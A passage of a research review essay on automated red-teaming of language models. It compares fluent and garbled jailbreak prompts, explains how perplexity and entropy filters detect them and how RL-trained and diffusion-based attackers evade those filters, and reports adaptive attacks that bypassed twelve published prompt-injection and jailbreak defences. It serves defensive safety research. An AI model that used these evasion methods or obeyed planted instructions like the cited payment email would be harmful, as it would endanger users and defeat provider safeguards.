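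An attack can have ordinary perplexity even if nothing in its design rewards fluency. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes prompts from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Given a harmful answer, it can fill in a question that might have come before it. These questions had about the same perplexity under the target model as prompts from two collections of ordinary instructions. This makes sense because the diffusion model samples text that resembles its training data, and no reward makes the text less like that data.

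The similar perplexities suggest that a filter would let most of these prompts through, although the successful ones may be less typical than the rest. The attack broke three ordinary open models on all 100 test requests, and three models with extra safety training on 88 to 100 of them. However, it had 2,000 attempts at each request, and only one had to succeed.

With so many attempts, a filter has to block nearly all of them to make much difference. Suppose each prompt has a 0.5% chance of working. If a filter blocks 90% of 2,000 attempts, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the remaining 200 will work. But the 1,800 blocked prompts would give the provider a good reason to suspend the account.

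Attackers trained by reinforcement learning can get past filters too. Wen and colleagues report that a perplexity filter flagged 85% of GCG's prompts but none of RL-Hammer's, and that two detectors trained to recognise prompt injection also missed most of RL-Hammer's prompts. The perplexity filter also passed all the plainly worded planted instructions in the same test, so RL-Hammer needed no special trick to get past it.

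### Tracking entropy along the prompt

A filter may be able to catch a fluent suffix by looking for the place where the text changes. The detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues built for this measures the model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, at each position:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Perplexity depends on which token came next, while entropy depends only on how the model spread its probability beforehand. An attacker that must keep every token natural has more choice at positions where many tokens would look natural. Optimised suffixes therefore often show a lasting rise in entropy, even when their perplexity is ordinary.

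To decide what counts as high, the detector uses the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that come before the user's text. It takes the median entropy m and the typical spread s over those instructions, rescales the entropy of each user token, and keeps a running total:

Zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / s

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), with W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. In ordinary text, Z should be negative about as often as positive, so W keeps falling back to zero. Suppose an 80-token request with an average Z of zero comes before a 20-token suffix with a steady Z of 0.8. If W is at zero when the suffix starts and the threshold is 12, the alarm goes off at the suffix's 15th token. The average Z over the whole prompt is only 0.16, which would be easy to miss.

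Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks that add an optimised suffix to a harmful request, and on 1,012 ordinary prompts. One of the five attack methods was AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write the suffixes. Half the ordinary prompts came from a multilingual collection of questions. The team chose all the ordinary prompts to match the fluent attacks in perplexity, so a filter on whole-prompt perplexity was bound to fail. The table shows the range of results over six open chat models.

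| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46–0.51 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity of windows, best size for each model | 0.77–0.91 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Running total of entropy | 0.82–0.91 | 0.77–0.85 |

AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random ordinary prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are attacks with the share of attacks that are flagged. Flagging every prompt in this balanced test would give an F1 of 0.67, so whole-prompt perplexity was useless here.

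The running total seems to matter more than entropy. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the detector had an F1 of 0.82, but a running total of ordinary negative log-probabilities reached 0.87. Token probabilities therefore still carry information about fluent suffixes, and averaging them over the whole prompt loses much of that information.

Neither version is accurate enough to block users automatically. On the same Llama 2 model, 20% of the prompts that the entropy detector flagged were ordinary. Combined with the F1 of 0.82, this implies that it flagged roughly one in five ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts in this test were unusually difficult to classify, but a real service also receives some that are difficult.

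The entropy detector's advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the detector's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. Part of the drop from the main results occurred because the test had far more ordinary prompts than attacks.

Another test used ordinary prompts with higher perplexity. Average F1 for windowed perplexity fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the entropy detector's stayed at about 0.82. But each test used newly chosen thresholds, so the result doesn't show how a filter tuned on one group of users would perform on another.

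The detector is also designed for attacks that begin partway through the user's text. Many attackers trained by reinforcement learning write the whole prompt, so there may be no shift from ordinary text to attack text to detect. The tests didn't cover instructions planted in web pages or tool outputs, which is the kind of attack RL-Hammer and PISmith are mainly used for.

A more realistic use for such a detector is to decide which prompts need a slower check, so that a false alarm uses some extra computation instead of blocking a user. In a simulated stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 attacks, the entropy detector avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard without lowering the overall F1. Windowed perplexity avoided 18%.

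The detector still sent about 10,000 prompts to Llama Guard to find at most 724 attacks. The 4% share of attacks in the stream was also high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues based it on published rates of toxic and unsafe inputs in general, and optimised suffixes are presumably much rarer.

### A common limit for comparing attacks

Comparing the success rates of fluent and garbled attacks is difficult if each study has its own rules about which prompts are acceptable. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose one limit for all of them. An attack counts only if its text is likely enough under an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it by counting sequences in a large body of text. For pairs of tokens, the basic estimate is

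p(b | a) = count(a b) / count(a)

The counts come from about a trillion tokens of text. The limit doesn't depend on any neural network, so it stays the same whichever model is under attack. A researcher can also look up which pairs made a prompt improbable.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted several well-known attacks to stay within the limit. Success rates against safety-trained models were lower than earlier work had reported, but attacks that search over individual tokens still did clearly better than those written by language models. The effective attacks relied on rare pairs of tokens, some typical of Reddit posts or computer code.

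This complicates the 2023 results. The original GCG is easy to block, but a search that takes the limit into account can still be effective. However, an n-gram limit is a loose test of fluency, because text made of common word pairs can still make no sense as a whole. A filter that scores text with a neural model might block some attacks that pass this limit.

### What a filter requires of an attacker

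A developer whose product has a filter can include the filter in training by giving blocked prompts no reward. This works like the log-probability cutoff that Kwon and colleagues used, except that the threshold comes from the product. Training then favors prompts that could reach the target, although the blocked ones may be worth studying for other reasons. The case for including the filter is weaker when the model's weights are public, since anyone can run the model without it.

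Passing a filter doesn't take much fluency. In the comparison by Wichers and colleagues, a pretrained attacker trained by reinforcement learning produced prompts with a typical perplexity of about 120, far below a threshold of 1,000. The need to pass a filter therefore can't justify a likelihood reward with no such cutoff, like ASTPrompter's.

Filters give developers a reason to prioritize fluent attacks, because a threshold can stop much of the gibberish with very little computation. But if attackers can easily write fluently, a filter is a weak defence that still blocks ordinary users. If the number of gibberish attacks in the earlier example fell from 20 to 2, the filter would block the same 10,000 ordinary prompts, or 5,000 for every attack it stopped. Many of those prompts would probably come from people writing about technical subjects or in languages the scoring model handles poorly.

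## Are the likely attacks the ones worth finding?

One reason to prefer fluent attacks is that they can get past a perplexity filter. In the 2025 revision of the ASTPrompter paper, Hardy and colleagues add that low-perplexity attacks are more likely to come up in harmless use and make better training examples. Security researchers, by contrast, tend to think an attack matters if a determined person can carry it out, however unlikely its text is.

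These views can differ greatly. Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day, and one in ten million belongs to a class of ordinary prompts that makes the target fail. Users then send such a prompt about 100 times a day. Suppose a jumbled string also makes the target fail, but its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ per query. It would take about 10³¹ days to come up by accident, far longer than the age of the universe. But anyone who knows the string can send it at will. If it spreads online and 1,000 people a day try it, it becomes ten times as common as the ordinary class, although its probability under a language model hasn't changed.

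### Failures that users meet by accident

Likely attacks matter most when the harm falls on people who weren't trying to cause it, such as a passenger who relies on a refund rule that a railway's help assistant made up. The number of such failures is

failures per day = N · Σₓ q(x) f(x)

where N is the number of queries a day, q(x) is the share of real queries that consist of prompt x, and f(x) is the chance that the target fails on it. On this view an attack is worth q(x) · f(x), multiplied by some measure of severity if certain failures do more harm than others.

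A GFlowNet attacker could in principle sample prompts in proportion to how often they cause failures for real users. It would do so if both exponents in the reward used by Lee and colleagues were 1, the judge's score were the true chance of failure, and the reference model matched real users.

Such an attacker would write many dull prompts. If a target receives a billion queries a day, 1% of them ask an ordinary question about refunds, and it gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 of those, it fails 1,000 times a day. A class of attacks that makes up one query in ten million and succeeds 90% of the time causes only 90 failures. Yet researchers usually count a prompt as a successful attack only if the judge's score exceeds 0.5, so the refund question would hardly ever count.

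The sum also covers many prompts, whereas a likelihood reward scores each one separately. Almost every exact string is improbable. At −3 nats per token, an ordinary 20-token question has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. At a billion queries a day, that exact wording would take around 10¹⁷ days to appear. A class of such questions reaches a total probability of one in ten million only if it contains about 10¹⁹ of them, all causing the same failure. This is an argument for dividing log-probability by length, as ASTPrompter does, because a longer question is less probable as a string but has more rewordings.

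A fluent attack that works in only one exact wording causes almost no accidental failures. To find out how broad a weakness is, a developer could have a language model reword the attack 100 times and count how many versions still work. If 80 do, the target probably has trouble with the subject, but if only two do, the attack probably depends on a quirk of its wording.

### Model probability and real use

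In their revised experiments, Hardy and colleagues use the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, before any chat or safety training, both as the main target and to score perplexity. The table shows the results of a single run, with perplexity calculated from the reported mean log perplexity.

| Source of the utterances | Perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 21 | 2.6% |
| Supervised training on toxic text | 34 | 7.4% |
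| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| Human-written provocations | 72 | 3.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 83 | 5.7% |

ASTPrompter had by far the highest success rate, with fairly low perplexity. Hardy and colleagues describe its inputs as 2.1 times more likely than those of earlier methods, which matches the per-token comparison with AdvPrompter. The supervised attacker had the second-highest success rate and produced slightly more predictable text than ASTPrompter.

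As in the GPT-2 experiments, low perplexity is a poor measure of real use. People's provocations averaged 1.2 nats per token lower in log-probability than the untrained model's own text. Over 20 tokens, that makes them about 30 billion times less likely under the model, even though only the provocations came from people. These writers were trying to cause trouble, so their prompts aren't typical of users either. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that fluency and likelihood are different, and cite the high perplexity of human prompts as an example.

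Checking the attacks' likelihood with a second language model does little to show whether people would write them. Hardy and colleagues paired each of four attackers with each of four targets, and mean log perplexity was between 1.2 and 3.6 in all 16 pairings, compared with 4.3 for the human provocations under Llama. The attackers' text is predictable under all the models, but the models may all differ from people in the same way.

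The revision also reports that low-perplexity utterances succeed more often than high-perplexity ones, regardless of the method used to generate them. This appears to conflict with its finding that training for success alone raises perplexity. The set-up may explain both findings, because each attack runs for three turns and an utterance's perplexity depends on the conversation so far. Once a conversation has turned abusive, further abuse is both more predictable and more likely to draw an unsafe reply, so low perplexity could accompany success without causing it.

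To measure how often a class of query really occurs, a developer needs logs of real use. If the class makes up one query in ten million, the developer needs about 30 million logged prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one example. A classifier could search those logs. If it wrongly flagged one prompt in 100,000, it would return about 300 false matches along with the three or so real ones, and a person could read them all.

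Logs can also correct a language model's probabilities. The developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of logged prompts and prompts written by the reference model. If D(x) is the probability it gives that prompt x came from the logs, then

q(x) / π₀(x) ≈ D(x) / (1 − D(x))

Suppose the classifier gives a misspelt complaint a 99.9% probability of being real. The complaint's estimated frequency is then about 1,000 times its probability under the reference model, which adds 6.9 nats to its log-probability. A polished but oddly formal question might get a 1% probability of being real, which subtracts 4.6 nats. The correction is least reliable for rare prompts, because the classifier's training data contains few or none like them.

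Before release, a product has no logs except those from a trial or an earlier product, and privacy rules may limit their use. Human ratings are then the main alternative. A developer could mix the attacker's prompts with real customers' messages and ask people to pick out the real ones. If they can't do better than chance, the prompts are realistic. Such ratings measure plausibility rather than frequency, because people can recognise an implausible message but can't tell a one-in-a-thousand message from a one-in-ten-million one.

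### Failures too rare to see in a test

A developer who knows how often a prompt occurs may still not know how often the target fails on it. If they sample 10,000 responses and find no failures, they can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce 300,000 failures a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) use small tests to forecast rare failures across many more queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the target's response shows an unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries and much higher for a few. The largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate it to sets up to 1,000 times larger than the one they tested. Such forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so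 they can't account for a prompt designed to cause the failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study small transformers with an exactly specified distribution of inputs. One approach they test is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a second distribution that produces the rare output more often and then corrects for the difference. If a trained attacker π supplied the inputs, the correction would be

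failure rate = E[f(x) · q(x) / π(x)], where x ~ π

Suppose half the attacker's prompts make the target fail, and each is 14 nats less probable in real use than under the attacker. The ratio of the two probabilities is then e⁻¹⁴, or about 8 in ten million, so the failure rate in real use is about 4 in ten million. At a billion prompts a day, that is about 400 failures. If the reference model stands in for real users, those 14 nats are the same log-ratio that the KL penalty uses. A developer could therefore let the attacker write improbable prompts and correct for their rarity afterwards.

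That only works if the attacker covers the target's failures. If the attacker has collapsed onto one kind of attack, the others rarely appear in the sample, and the estimate is too low. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling beat extrapolation from the model's output scores, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton care about rare outputs partly because a change in the inputs can make them much more common.

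Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains attackers to find prompts that lead to strange or harmful behaviour in ordinary-looking conversations. Its 2025 report, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, introduces "propensity bounds" for behaviours that are too rare to show up in a few samples. In the simplest version of such a bound, a second model g writes responses to prompt x that all show the behaviour, and p is the target:

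log P(behaviour | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x) − log g(y | x)], where y ~ g

If g's responses have an average log-probability of −20 nats under g and −32 under the target, the target shows the behaviour at least e⁻¹² of the time, or about 6 times in a million. Ten ordinary samples would almost certainly not include the behaviour, so an attacker rewarded only for visible failures would learn nothing from this prompt. The attacker can use the bound to compare how close different prompts are to causing the behaviour.

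### Making rare failures rarer

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) share this concern about scale, because even a one-in-a-million failure is a serious risk for a model that may answer billions of queries. Their method, RePULSe, searches for rare bad responses to given prompts rather than for new prompts.

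Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with such responses because it directly lowers the probability only of what the model happens to write. As bad responses become rarer, training sees fewer of them and stops making progress. RePULSe adds a second model that learns to sample from

σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−τ · r(x, y))

where r is the reward for response y, and τ sets how strongly the sampling favours low rewards. This has the same form as the best attacker under a KL penalty, except that it covers responses instead of prompts and favours the worst ones. Training then lowers the main model's probability of writing these samples while also raising its average reward in the usual way.

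A small experiment with a reduced version of GPT-2 shows the effect most clearly. The model completed one sentence with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. That probability fell quickly and then levelled off under ordinary reinforcement learning, but kept falling to a much lower level under RePULSe. Average reward was almost the same for both methods.

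Larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe again gave a better balance between average reward and the share of very bad responses, even with half as many updates to the main model. But the team tested each trained model on 50,000 or 10,000 responses, too few to measure failure rates as low as one in a million, which only the two-token experiment could detect.

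RePULSe also seems to help against improbable attacks. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, on ten prompts and counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses was very bad. GCG appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe. Ten prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that accidental failures and deliberately induced ones may share some causes. If the target already has a small chance of writing a harmful response, a strange string may work just by raising that chance.

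### Failures that someone will look for

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should be judged by the strongest adversary it might face. They say developers test defences too gently, using either fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose search methods with little compute. A real adversary can study the defence and change the attack until it works.

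For such an adversary, the natural probability of a prompt is irrelevant. What counts is whether any prompt within reach makes the target fail. Accidental harm is a sum over prompts weighted by frequency, but an adversary needs only the best one:

worst case = max f(x), over every prompt x the adversary can find

The string with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ adds practically nothing to the sum and may still be the maximum. A likelihood penalty can keep a red-teaming run from finding it, which would make the target look safer than it is. An attacker that always wrote this string would have a KL of 92 nats and so a penalty of 9.2 at β = 0.1, far more than the reward a successful attack could earn.

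Planted instructions are the clearest example. Nobody accidentally writes an email that tells the railway's assistant to pay £500 into a stranger's account. The accidental failure rate for this kind of attack is essentially zero, so it doesn't measure how well the assistant would resist a thief.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Their attacks came from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model rewrites prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they expected to work best. They bypassed all 12, in most cases with a success rate above 90%. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited scoring errors.

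Two defences against planted instructions, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, make the user's real task stand out to the target. The standard attacks in AgentDojo, a fixed test, succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Against another defence, which adds an optimised instruction to block harmful requests, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient method 96%.

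Some of these attacks are readable. One printed example presents the planted task as a required step before the user's own request, and another puts a dangerous question into a spy story. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. They also note that expert humans regularly outperform automated attacks. People mostly write in words. A developer who cares only about adversaries may therefore still collect mostly fluent attacks, because those are easier to find.

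That supports starting with a pretrained attacker, but not penalising improbable text. People's provocations tend to be less probable than a model's own writing, so a strong penalty could steer an attacker away from the kind of prompt a skilled person would try.

Judging defences by the worst case can't show which one is better if they all eventually fail. Nasr and colleagues set aside how hard each defence is to break, and argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on a group of graphics processors. That is reasonable if a single success does great damage or if an attacker can share what works. For lesser harms, the effort required matters more, because most people who want to misuse a chatbot will give up long before putting in that much.

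A provider can block a published string by matching it exactly, but a method that makes new ones with few resources remains a threat. The method and the resources it requires therefore matter more to a developer than any particular string.

### What an attack can teach

An attack can also be worth finding because it helps developers improve the target, by revealing a weakness or serving as a training example. This is true even if the attack never comes up in real use and no adversary discovers it.

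Readable attacks are easier to group and study, but broken text can also be informative. Hong and colleagues, for example, learned from the unfinished sentences that Dolly continued. Developers may learn more from a high-perplexity prompt whose success has a simple explanation than from a fluent one whose success nobody can explain.

Attacks used as training data go into safety tuning, which usually means fine-tuning the target to refuse them. Hardy and colleagues argue that low-perplexity examples should work best for this, citing research that found a correlation between perplexity and how well models learned from their pretraining data. But learning to predict text is different from learning to avoid it, so the best examples for one may not be best for the other.

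Training a target to refuse likely prompts also carries a greater risk of side effects. Text that real users might send resembles many harmless prompts, and a target that learns to refuse it may start to refuse those as well. The example attacks in *Active Attacks* include simple yes-or-no questions about whether certain hostile feelings are wrong, which someone could easily ask in good faith. Teaching a target to refuse a jumbled string does users almost no harm, because they never send one, but it probably protects them from very little.

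### Results of safety tuning

Five of the projects discussed earlier tuned a target on the attacks they had found. Most of the tests follow the same steps:

1. Each red-teaming method produces a set of attack prompts.
2. A separate copy of the target learns to refuse the prompts in each set.
3. Prompts from every method then test every tuned copy.

Lee and colleagues did this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1,024 prompts from each of six methods. They instructed the target to refuse, and it wrote its own refusals. The copy tuned on prompts from the smoothed GFlowNet was best at resisting attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, and none of the other tuned copies could resist the smoothed GFlowNet's attacks. Scores on six general tasks hardly changed.

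They credit the variety of the prompts, which is plausible. The repetitive prompts from plain reinforcement learning and the unsuccessful ones from the method with novelty rewards would have made poor training data whether or not they were fluent.

*Active Attacks* repeated the exercise with four targets of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A target counts as defending against an attack if the judge puts the probability that its response is harmful below 50%. The table shows the average share of attacks that the tuned targets defended against.

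| Source of the training prompts | Attacks defended |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 39.6% |
| Supervised attacker | 55.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful for separating likelihood from variety. According to the paper, both attackers receive the same kind of reward, including the reference model's probability, and differ only in the repeated safety-tuning and restarts. In the printed examples, the ordinary GFlowNet repeatedly generates questions about how to find someone's home address, while the version with Active Attacks covers several kinds of harm. The Active Attacks version succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target tuned on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, while the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a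 target tuned on the Active Attacks prompts. A stronger preference for probable text can't explain this difference, because the reward didn't give the Active Attacks version such a preference.

Zhao and colleagues also report that models tuned on prompts from their constrained attacker, DiveR-CT, were safer than models tuned on prompts from earlier methods. Their main comparison, the curiosity-driven attacker, already had a penalty that kept gibberish to a similar level, so the benefit probably came from the variety of the prompts here too.

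Kwon and colleagues found a similar imbalance between their attacker, Stable-GFlowNet, and the older GFlowNet. They tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer each method's attacks with a fixed refusal. The next table gives the attackers' success rates, averaged over three trials. Rainbow Teaming has a language model vary prompts across a fixed grid of styles and topics.

| Source of the target's training prompts | Older GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet |
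|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 93.75% | 92.55% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.13% | 83.24% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.86% | 56.25% |
| Older GFlowNet | 4.69% | 22.53% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03% | 0.75% |

Before tuning, the two attackers succeeded about equally often. After the target was tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the older GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03% of the time, or about once across three trials of 1,024 prompts each. When the target was instead tuned on the older GFlowNet's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.53% of the time.

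Stable-GFlowNet's prompts only had to pass a fluency threshold, while the older method rewarded likelihood throughout. Yet Stable-GFlowNet produced the better training data, which is the opposite of what we would expect if low perplexity mattered most. But the two attackers also differed in method and in the variety of their prompts, so the comparison can't show how much fluency contributed. The same is true of the comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues.

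Of the five, only Hardy and colleagues tuned a target specifically to test low-perplexity attacks. They paired text from their attacker with text from an untrained model, and trained GPT-2 to prefer the untrained model's version. They then tested GPT-2 against a different attacker, based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and report that tuning cut the unsafeness of GPT-2's responses by 45% on average.

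That figure is consistent with the scores for GPT-2's own replies, which fell from 0.082 to 0.046 with one set of opening prompts and from 0.160 to 0.076 with another. The scores for whole exchanges, including the attacker's words, fell by only 12% to 15%. More importantly, the team didn't tune a second copy on high-perplexity attacks, so the experiment shows that low-perplexity attacks can be useful training data, but not that they are more useful than high-perplexity ones.

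None of these tests shows that a tuned target would withstand a determined adversary. Lee and colleagues tested tuned models on prompts from attackers trained against the original target, and Kwon and colleagues describe their comparison as a test of how well attacks transfer. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on fixed attacks of this kind. Three of the 12 defences they bypassed also used training on adversarial examples. A stricter test would train a new attacker against each tuned target and measure how much harder the target had become to break.

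A high defence rate can also result from excessive caution, since a target that refused everything would score 100%. Lee and colleagues' check on general tasks makes blanket refusal unlikely, but such tasks contain few harmless questions on sensitive subjects, where unnecessary refusals are most likely.

To isolate the effect of fluency, a researcher would need two sets of attacks that match in number, subject, variety and success rate but differ in perplexity. ASTPrompter is a convenient starting point because a single weight controls how strongly it favours probable text. The researcher could train attackers at several weights, pick matching sets of prompts from their output, and tune a copy of the target on each set. They would then test the tuned copies against newly trained attackers and on a large sample of real users' messages, including harmless ones that resemble the attacks.
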